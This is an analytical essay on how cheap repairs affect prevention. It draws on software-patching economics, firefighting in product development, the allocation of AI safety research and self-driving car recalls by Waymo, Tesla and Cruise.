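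In Choudhary and Zhang's model in *Patching the Cloud* (2015), a vendor that hosts its software does best to test less than a vendor of installed software. The hosting vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and fixes a smaller share of them afterwards, but still makes a larger profit.

A vendor that fixes a smaller share of its defects can still fix more defects in total. Suppose a vendor of hosted software releases a program with 100 defects and fixes 60% of them, which leaves 40. A vendor of installed software releases one with 60 defects and fixes 70%, or 42, which leaves 18. In this example, the hosted vendor does more repair and less prevention, and its customers end up with more defects.

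But Choudhary and Zhang found that patching can leave fewer defects than is socially efficient, even for the hosted vendor. Fixing the rest would then cost more than it was worth. As with Spier's duty to warn, less prevention can go with a better overall result.

The vendor in this model did not become more careful when it bore more of the cost of failures. This weakens the optimistic argument that AI developers will be careful with hosted models because they have to deal with the failures themselves. A chatbot's provider may also bear less of the cost than the hosted vendor does. When a hosted payroll program crashes, its vendor has to get it running again, but when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the provider's computers keep working and the harm falls on the user.

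### What makes vendors patch faster

Researchers have much better data on how quickly vendors repair flaws than on how much effort vendors put into preventing them. Security researchers and public bodies record when someone reports a flaw and when the vendor releases a patch, so anyone can calculate the time between the two.

Software vendors fix security flaws faster when the flaws are made public. CERT/CC, an American body that collects reports of security flaws, gives a vendor 45 days to write a patch and then publishes the flaw whether or not the patch is ready. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

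Competition also leads vendors to release patches earlier. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied flaws that affected several vendors at once. A vendor that releases a patch reveals the flaw to everyone, including hackers who can use it against the other vendors. The threat of this disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days. Competition from vendors of similar products, whose customers could compare how quickly each responded, brought them forward by 52 days on average.

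They also found that vendors with 10% more sales release patches about 2.5 days earlier. This fits the fixed-cost argument, because a patch that protects more customers is worth finishing sooner. Larger vendors might also patch faster because they have more engineers.

A later study of browsers, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), suggests that competition has the opposite effect. It examined 586 security flaws that browser makers fixed between 2007 and 2016. Browser makers released patches faster when fewer firms dominated the market, although this advantage shrank when one firm was far ahead of the rest. The more dominant a firm was, the more slowly it patched.

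Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from traffic. In Jo's model, each of n equal firms chooses a level of security proportional to the square root of (n − 1)/n². A monopolist chooses none, since its users have nowhere else to go. Security is highest with two firms, and with ten it is 40% lower, because each firm has less to gain from a given improvement. Arora, Forman and colleagues measured competition by looking at vendors that shared a flaw, while Jo measured it by how concentrated a single market was. Neither study is enough to conclude that more competition among AI developers would speed up their repairs.

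Vendors also seem to patch faster when they face legislative pressure, according to Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*. They found that vendors fix flaws that expose or corrupt data faster than flaws that make a system unavailable.

These studies measure the days from the discovery of a flaw to its repair, and none measures prevention. A vendor can shorten that time while testing more, less or the same amount. It might even patch faster because it moved engineers from testing to repair. Jo treats patching speed as a measure of a firm's investment in security, which is reasonable for comparing responses to known flaws but leaves out what the firm did to prevent flaws.

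Pressure to patch quickly could either reduce or increase prevention. Faster patches avert more of the harm from each bug, so there is less to gain from testing. But public disclosure embarrasses vendors and exposes their customers to attack, which makes each bug more expensive. Choi and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which software companies lost an average of 0.76% of their market value when a flaw became public. In their own model, compulsory disclosure leads the vendor to invest more in security before release. Though theoretical, this result is a reason to favour disclosure rules over rules that only set a deadline for repairs.

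Compulsory disclosure of software flaws helps hackers as well as users, so it can do more harm than good when hackers probably wouldn't have found the flaw themselves and many users won't install the patch.

### Patches that users do not install

Many organisations are slow to install software patches. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023), in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, tracked the software that more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations used to run their websites between 2000 and 2018. All of them used Apache, a free program whose developers published every update with a list of the flaws it fixed. Nearly 76% of the organisations with a severe flaw left the fix uninstalled for at least six months. Announcing that an update fixed a severe flaw did not prompt them to install it.

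Delay in installing a patch can cause harm that the patch cannot undo. In 2017, hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw that could have been patched two months earlier, and exposed the private information of more than 143 million people.

Laziness is one reason patches go uninstalled. Another is that an update can break other programs, so companies have to test it first. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that organisations with more complicated websites took longer to update. In a model by Choi and colleagues, some users always remain unpatched because they rely on others to patch. If everyone else had installed a patch, hackers would have no reason to attack, so any one user could safely skip it.

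Organisations that used cloud hosting for their websites installed updates faster, and users of a hosted AI model have nothing to install at all.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The fixed-cost argument applies almost unchanged to hosted AI models. Retraining a model or writing a filter costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Many chatbots also have free versions, so their providers, unlike the monopolist in Arora and colleagues' model, don't hold back sales. There is therefore less reason to think they release too late.

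Fixes are less reliable for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can often be confident that this particular fault is gone. A language model has no such line to correct, so developers turn to fixes such as filters, which can miss a reworded request, and retraining, which can introduce new faults. No fix helps someone who has already acted on dangerous advice.

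In the earlier example, patches averted 80% of the harm. If a chatbot provider's filter instead catches 60% of the ways a fault can come up, and half of the harm happens before the provider installs it, the filter averts only 30%. With 200,000 users and the same costs as before, releasing now and repairing later costs $10.25 per user, so testing for three months is cheaper at $8.50.

With 100 million users, the filter costs less than a cent per user. Releasing now and repairing later costs $7.01 per user, while testing for three months first and then making the same repair costs $7.31, so the provider releases immediately even though its fix is poor. At this scale, a fix only has to avert a quarter of the harm to make testing a bad investment for the provider.

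Side effects can reverse the decision. If the filter causes new harm equal to a tenth of the original harm, its net benefit falls to 20%, and the provider is better off testing first. A provider that overlooks these side effects, or overestimates how much its filter catches, will test too little even judged by its own costs and benefits.

Harm to outsiders can also make immediate release the wrong choice for society. Suppose each bug does an extra cent of harm per user to people who are not customers, and the filter reduces this harm by 30% too. With this harm included, releasing now costs $7.71 per user and testing first costs $7.59. The provider still releases now because it bears none of the extra harm.

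AI providers also get less help from their users in finding faults than software makers do. A program that crashes can send a report automatically, but a chatbot usually gives wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones, and the user may never find out. Someone who misread a liver test because of one of Google's summaries would have had no reason to complain. When faults go unreported, the provider starts repairing them later, and more harm is done before any fix arrives.

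## Engineering teams that spend their time on urgent repairs

A company can't hire specialists in the middle of a crisis, so it borrows staff from other work, usually the work with the most distant deadline. In the economic models of recalls and patches, by contrast, a company that wants more repair simply pays for it.

*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) describes a project it calls Project X at a large American maker of recreational products. The project started late because another had run into technical trouble. Its team hurried through the early planning and spent most of its time on design. Prototypes revealed serious flaws only a few months before launch. Developers worked almost non-stop, carried parts to the testing stations by hand and visited suppliers in person. The product launched on time, with a few minor issues left to fix in the field, and the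 company felt good about the effort. One manager there said, "We are a good fourth-quarter team."

The rescue took engineers off other projects, but managers did not change those projects' schedules. The later products therefore went into design with poorly developed concepts and needed rescuing too.

### How urgent repairs spread to the next product

Repenning and colleagues call this firefighting, the unplanned use of developers and other resources to fix problems found late in development. Much of this work happens before launch, whereas recalls and patches fix products already released. But the mechanism requires only that urgent repairs and early preventive work draw on the same people and that the repairs take priority, which can also be true after release.

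The research took more than five years and began with four companies, in cars, telecommunications, semiconductors and recreational products. The researchers then followed one company through three consecutive model years and interviewed every team that completed a product. They used these cases to build a computer simulation. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) presents its formal version.

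The simulated company launches one product a year and works on two at a time. This year's product is in design and testing. Next year's is at an earlier stage, where engineers find out what customers need, settle the scope and check that the chosen technology works. The company can skip these early tasks and still launch, but more of the later design work will then come out wrong. Trouble spreads in four steps:

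1. Engineers find more problems than expected in this year's product.
2. Managers move staff onto it, because its launch is closest.
3. The company completes less of the early work on next year's product.
4. That product reaches the design stage with more faults, and managers have to move staff again.

The same loop can also reduce urgent repairs. When a team has few late problems one year, it has more time for early work, so its next product has fewer faults to fix late.

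### The tipping point

The tipping point is the share of early work below which the share completed keeps falling each year. In one example from the simulation, a company that completes 60% of its early work this year completes about 75% next year and nearly all of it the year after. A company that completes 40% this year completes only about 25% next year and eventually none. Two companies with the same staff and workload can end up at these opposite extremes because one completed somewhat more of its early work at the start.

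A temporary overload can cause a permanent decline. The simulated company recovered after its workload rose by 20% for one year, but it never recovered from a 25% increase of the same length, even though its workload went back to normal.

A hypothetical team has 100 staff-weeks a year and normally spends 60 on repair and 40 on prevention. If a shock raises repair to 80 staff-weeks, the team loses 20 staff-weeks of prevention. The later effect depends on how much future repair each lost week causes.

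| Year | Repair if each missed week adds 1.5 weeks | Repair if each missed week adds 0.5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 60 |
| Shock | 80 | 80 |
| One year later | 90 | 70 |
| Two years later | 105 | 65 |

In the first case, the 20 missed weeks add 30 weeks of repair, bringing the total to 90. The team then misses 30 weeks of early work, and repair rises to 105 weeks, which is more than the team has. In the second case, repair falls a little each year until the team is back to normal. If r is this year's weeks of repair and k is the number of extra weeks of repair that each missed week causes, next year's repair is 60 + k·(r − 60). The excess over 60 grows if k is above 1 and shrinks if k is below 1.

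With k at 1.5, even a tiny shock would send this team into decline, because it has no spare time. If it had 110 staff-weeks, with 10 unassigned, the same shock would make it miss only 10 weeks of early work, and repair would fall to 75 weeks, then 67.5, then 60. The team would go into decline only if a shock pushed repair above 90 weeks, leaving time for less than half its early work. With 5 spare weeks, the limit would be 75 weeks of repair, and the team would have to complete at least three-quarters of its early work to avoid decline.

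Repenning and colleagues also found in their simulation that the busier a company normally is, the more early work it has to complete to avoid getting stuck in urgent repairs, and the smaller the shock that will push it there. They recommend keeping some staff unassigned, though this reduces output in normal years.

The 20% and 25% thresholds come from one simulated company and should not be applied to a real one. The paper itself describes an actual organisation's tipping point as difficult to locate. The field studies better support the individual links, especially the habit of assigning staff to whichever project is closest to launch.

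Some obvious responses fail in the simulations. Fixing only the important faults saves time at first, but the product disappoints customers and increases the pressure on the next one. New development tools take time to learn, and that extra work can push an overloaded team into constant urgent repairs.

Postponing a troubled product also fails if nothing else changes, because the product keeps using staff until it launches, and the team then has two products in the late stage the next year. To let the team recover, the company also has to delay later launches or skip one. Delaying a release is therefore not always an effective form of prevention. A developer that holds back one AI model for more testing but keeps the next on schedule may be taking time from the next model's tests.

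### Why managers reward repair

Managers often fail to notice this pattern and stop it. Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil, cars and recreational products.

Repenning and Sterman explain that when a plant skips maintenance, it produces more that week, but its machines break down months later, when few people connect the breakdowns with the skipped maintenance. They call the result the capability trap, in which the organisation works harder and harder while its equipment, skills and procedures get worse.

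Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from pressing their staff. In one of the paper's examples, they want six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by skipping training and improvement work. Managers can't see where the hours came from, so they conclude that people had been slacking and that pressure works, and they overestimate the gain from harder work by a factor of three. When performance later falls, they apply more pressure.

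Repair is also much easier to reward than prevention, because everyone can see who saved a failing project but not who prevented a problem. The paper takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. A project leader at one of the companies, who had risen by delivering troubled programs, said that its "culture rewards the heroes". As such leaders reach senior positions, they tend to promote others like themselves.

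Fear of blame makes repairs more expensive. In all the organisations Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems from their managers. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each concealed known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first. The company then discovered the problems late, when they cost more to fix.

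### Companies that got out of the trap

The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry. Yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace problems like this to the cost cuts that followed the 1973 oil crisis. Plants had to repair critical equipment when it broke, so managers who needed to save money cut planned maintenance instead. More equipment then broke, which left mechanics even less time for planned work.

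A Du Pont team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game for the company's employees. Players who stuck to the usual policy kept costs low for a while, but then breakdowns increased. Switching to planned maintenance raised costs at first and lowered them later. About 1,200 people had played the game by the end of 1992.

Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, while they rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Pump reliability also improved faster at the adopting plants. However, Repenning and Sterman do not describe any random assignment, so managers at the adopting plants may already have cared more about maintenance.

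At Du Pont, a member of the team warned that once problems became rare, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Prevention would then lose staff because it had succeeded, which is a different route to crowding out from the one in the simulation. Company-wide job cuts did limit the program's expansion.

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994, and 80% of its employees eventually took part. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but managers persisted because they had seen the same increase in the game. The average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58, and the number of failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The program cost $320,000 a year and created an estimated $43 million a year in value. BP had announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, but in 1998 another company agreed to buy it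 and keep it running.

These figures come from industry conference papers and a personal communication, and the threat of closure may have motivated the staff as much as the game did. Those caveats less easily explain one project at Lima, where a team stopped the refinery from burning off butane and saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000. Members of the team had known how to do it for eight years but had thought they had no time or resources for it.

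Managers in the other initiatives that succeeded also often reserved the time they saved for further improvement. Progress stalled where managers responded to the savings by cutting staff or raising targets.

### How the model applies to AI developers

AI developers also work on overlapping products. Their staff train and test the next model while customers use the current one, so the number of incidents OpenAI had under review in 2026 matters.

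In the simulation, work on a product ends when it launches. A hosted AI model may need repairs for as long as people use it, which makes the problem worse. A developer that supports several generations of models at once can have urgent work on all of them.

Many AI fixes take very little staff time, which usually helps teams recover from a shock. If a missed week of testing lets through a fault that one engineer can filter out in two days, the missed week adds only 0.4 weeks of repair, and the team recovers. But if the fault requires retraining and a new round of safety tests, the missed week could easily add more than a week.

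Cheap repairs can reduce prevention by giving a developer less reason to test, as the earlier models show, though they are unlikely to leave it short of staff. Expensive repairs give a developer good reason to test but may leave it without enough people to do so.

A weak fix can cause both problems. Suppose the filter blocks one phrasing of a harmful request, but the fault comes back in nine others. If each phrasing takes two days to block, the developer spends 20 working days on the fault, even though each fix looked quick at the time.

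### Where AI safety effort goes

Repair does not feature heavily in what developers publish, although it ought to if it had taken over AI safety work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search, followed by a check with a language model, identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. Companies contributed to 383 of these and universities to 795.

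The researchers then used a language model to sort each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and evaluation, and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Both mostly concern models before release. Even among the testing papers, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with models in use, by a rough count that also relied on language models. Risks after deployment were a low priority for companies throughout the period.

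A separate keyword search for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright found the equivalent of 67 company papers and 217 university papers. These were 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The keywords identify a paper's subject but not the stage of a product's life it deals with. Only 18% of the papers that matched on finance were about safety, and a paper on how to train a model to make fewer factual errors would count even though that is prevention.

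The most direct evidence on repair comes from Strauss and colleagues, who found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole collection. Moderation and filtering are among the most common ways to fix a deployed model.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies also concentrate on measuring dangerous abilities, setting conditions for release and restricting use, and neglect how organisations would respond together if those measures failed. The policies do include monitoring after release and commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each company's triggers and plans are mostly internal, so a laboratory, a cloud provider and a government might first learn of each other's plans during a crisis.

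Mengesha's explanation is that preparation benefits everyone, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for staff to stand by. He proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, including what would trigger action and what resources they would commit. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues extend the argument to governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). In a small pilot, they judged that most of the government responses they rated would not be ready in time without specific preparation, but this result is very tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities.

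Mengesha thinks societies probably underinvest in AI safety as a whole, and he does not want developers to do less prevention, which he thinks still offers the greatest expected benefit against threats to human survival. But he argues that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, so the next dollar may do more good if spent on response. He adds that a society with little capacity to respond has to rely on prevention alone. If he is right, the shortage of repair is the more pressing problem, at least for failures that no single company can handle.

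Both works are therefore evidence against the simple claim that repair dominates AI safety, but the evidence is weak because papers and policies are poor measures of what companies spend.

Preventive work is much more likely than repair work to produce a paper. A new training method is a research result, while a week spent tracing why a chatbot gave bad advice usually ends in an internal report. Suppose a company has 10 people on alignment research who publish 20 papers a year, and 40 people on incidents who publish one. About 95% of its papers would be on prevention, even though 80% of the staff worked on repair.

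Companies also choose what to publish. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's records of failures in use can expose it to lawsuits, and that companies now keep some research internal for competitive reasons. Their count left out system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, which would have raised the total for prevention. The count also ended in March 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

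A written policy is an even less reliable guide to what a company spends. A company can promise thorough testing without hiring any testers, or run a large response team that its policy barely mentions.

### No published split of safety spending

No major AI laboratory appears to have published how it divides its safety spending between prevention and repair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai, but doesn't list safety separately. Its categories are computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. For Anthropic, even staff costs are not available separately.

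Anthropic reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 in the filing for its stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. Neither total shows how much computing power went to safety tests or how much went to retraining models that had failed.

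Staff numbers are not much better evidence. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argues that safety staffing is tiny compared with the effort to make models more powerful. But she relies on what she calls a "rough estimate", and a total for safety staff would not separate testers from people who handle incidents.

Job advertisements show where companies want to grow. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. More customers will probably mean more failures to deal with. But advertisements don't show how many people are hired or what work they end up doing. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and an engineer hired to test models may spend half the year on incidents.

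Even a published split would not settle the main question. In the illustration, a rise in repair from 60 weeks to 80 was harmless for one team and ruinous for another, though both would have reported the same figures that year. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know which tests each team had skipped and how much of the next year's repair work those tests would have prevented.

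## Self-driving cars recalled by software update

AI laboratories can keep most of their repairs private, but a company that puts driving software on American roads has to report each safety defect to the government, even if it has already fixed the defect with a software update. The reports are public and usually show when a failure happened and when the fix arrived.

### How recall law applies to driving software

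The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to recall products with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The law covers a vehicle's design and performance as well as broken parts. Driving software can therefore be defective even if it runs as its programmers intended, and a recall can be required before anyone is injured.

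The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces this law. It doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, because American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. Most of its power over driving software therefore applies after release.

The manufacturer must file the recall within days of deciding that a safety defect exists. NHTSA can push the company towards that decision by opening a preliminary evaluation, demanding documents, and then starting a longer engineering analysis. The agency can eventually order a recall, which the company may fight in court, but companies usually agree to a "voluntary" one first.

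The manufacturer must provide a free remedy and describe it to NHTSA. In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its cars over a problem with flooded roads before it had finished a fix. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required it to describe one in an amended report. If NHTSA doubts that a finished remedy is adequate, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

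In an ordinary recall, owners get a letter and take their cars to a garage. With an over-the-air update, each car downloads new software through its internet connection. A remote fix for a safety defect still counts as a recall. In 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped its cars detect the lights of emergency vehicles. Waymo owns all the cars it recalls, so it doesn't need to send letters.

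Remote updates can make a recall far cheaper. Suppose a company has sold 2 million cars, and extra testing before sale would have cut the chance of a software defect from 20% to 10%. If a garage visit costs the company $100 per car and every owner comes in, a recall costs $200 million, so the testing saves $20 million in repairs on average. If the company can instead write and send an update for $3 million, the testing saves only $300,000. This illustrates the economists' argument that cheap remedies weaken prevention. However, a defect can also lead to crashes, lawsuits and lost sales, and an update reduces these only if it works and arrives in time.

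### Waymo's recalls

Waymo filed recalls over gates and school buses in 2025 and at least four more in 2026.

| Problem | Vehicles | Incidents behind the recall | Fix on all cars | Recall report | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | December 26, 2024 | May 12, 2025 | No further collisions reported in the filing |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | November 17, 2025 | December 10, 2025 | More incidents, and a federal inquiry |
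| Flooded roads | 3,791 | One empty car drove into floodwater | Driving limits on April 20, 2026; final fix still in development in May | May 6, 2026 | Unclear |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | June 29, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | More entries from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | None by late November 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Freeway service halted |
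| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | One collision | November 6, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Too early to tell |

In the gates case, the recall was mostly a formality. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the company was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It finished updating its cars in December 2024 and filed the recall more than four months later to meet its reporting obligations. Waymo claimed only that the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

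In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The school bus fault began in August 2025, when Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses, and the new software wrongly identified some cars as blocking a stopped bus, so they drove on while its stop arm was still out.

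Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports led the agency to open an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a hotfix instead of waiting for its next regular release, and that every affected car had it by November 17. The fix took eight weeks from the first known case, far faster than most recalls that require a garage visit.

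Waymo might have been able to act even sooner. It reported that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so going back to the earlier software would presumably have stopped it. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why it kept the new version running. The older version may have lacked other safety improvements.

The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the 19 violations it had documented came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the hotfix. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal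 school bus passing* (2025). The prospect of a quick fix may have displaced a stronger remedy as well as prevention, since a pause during those hours would have protected children whether or not the software worked.

The problem continued after the fix. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

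This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 30 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March. But citations probably undercount violations, because they depend on someone catching the car.

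### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway fix was less successful. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On May 18, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by passing between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding other hazards.

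Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. It began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway trips on June 25 and had updated every car by June 29. The update made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes from October 1 to November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

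That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with the 13 that Waymo described over 38 days in the spring. The two counts may use different definitions, and Waymo's freeway mileage may have changed between them. Still, they provide little evidence that the June update had solved the problem.

Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall. It still had no remedy when it announced the recall, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. The same day, it filed a second recall, for cars that didn't respond properly to people directing traffic by hand. One car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and then collided. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that fault almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

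On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possible floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Restricting where its cars can drive costs a company more than a software fix. Waymo kept its full service after the school bus hotfix, but it loses fares for as long as its cars have to avoid a road. That gives it a reason to get the final repair right and perhaps to test more carefully next time.

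### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autopilot. It eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused Autopilot in ways that Tesla could have foreseen.

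Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars, almost 28 months after the investigation began. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, though Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes a remote update with more prominent warnings, extra checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspension from the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks.

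Tesla's update had fixed 1,821,966 cars (90%) by the company's first quarterly report and 2,007,492 (99%) by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). By contrast, owners leave about a third of recalled vehicles unrepaired, according to an estimate that Spier cites.

In April 2024, after learning of 20 crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the update had made drivers safer (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other Tesla updates that seemed to address the same concerns.

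Twenty crashes among two million cars are weak evidence of a bad fix unless we know how many would have happened without it. NHTSA's own test provides more direct evidence. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that, with the camera obscured, the agency could find no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with and without the update. That result covers only one condition, so the update may have helped in others.

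As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced whether it will accept the remedy or push Tesla to do more.

A remedy's benefit depends on how many products it reaches and how much of the danger it removes from each. A garage repair that reaches two-thirds of cars and fully fixes them removes 67% of the danger. A remote update that reaches 99% of cars but only halves the danger in each removes about 50%. A company that looks only at how many cars each remedy reaches could easily think the remote update was better.

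### Cruise's lost permit

Fixing the software was a small part of what one failure cost Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its complaint centred on whether the company had shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide within days. In November it recalled 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them from pulling over after a similar crash.

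By the end of the year Cruise's chief executive had resigned and the company had cut about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A company that could lose its permit has a reason to test its cars even when software updates are cheap. Suppose patching a fault costs $3 million, but each serious failure also has a 5% chance of shutting down a business worth $2 billion. A failure then costs $103 million on average. Testing that cuts the chance of failure from 4% to 2% saves an average of $2.06 million, compared with $60,000 if the company had to pay only for the patch.

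Cruise lost more than it would have from a software fault alone. The company might have kept its permits, or recovered them sooner, if regulators had trusted its account of the crash. General Motors also cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The case gives other companies a strong reason to be open with regulators and a somewhat weaker reason to test more.

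### What public recalls reveal about testing

The Waymo and Tesla cases support part of the theory by showing that companies readily use remote repair, which is quick and reaches nearly every car. But the repairs may be less effective than they look, since at least two of Waymo's fixes were followed by more incidents of the kind they were meant to stop.

Mandatory reporting makes such repeats harder to hide. Waymo had to state when it finished its school bus update, so NHTSA could separate incidents before that date from those after it. Without the June recall, the closed-lane incidents in October might have looked like a new problem.

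But the federal review of remedies has been slow. NHTSA opened its school bus query almost a year after Waymo finished the update, and the Tesla query has lasted longer than the investigation that led to the recall. A company that expects years to pass before anyone rejects a weak fix has less reason to get the fix right the first time. California acted much faster with Waymo and Cruise because it could restrict their permission to operate without first proving that a particular remedy had failed.

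The reports also contain little about prevention. In its filings on gates, school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo did not use the form's field for the cause of the defect, although it explained the school bus fault elsewhere in that report. None of the four describes the tests Waymo ran before releasing the software or explains why those tests missed the problem. The reports give an almost day-by-day account of the repair, but they don't show whether Waymo had tested less because it knew it could send out a fix.

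Less testing might sometimes be reasonable. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, holding the whole fleet back for another year of tests could have led to more injuries, because people would have driven many of those trips themselves. Testers may also not think of very unusual situations, such as an officer who disappears from view halfway through a signal.

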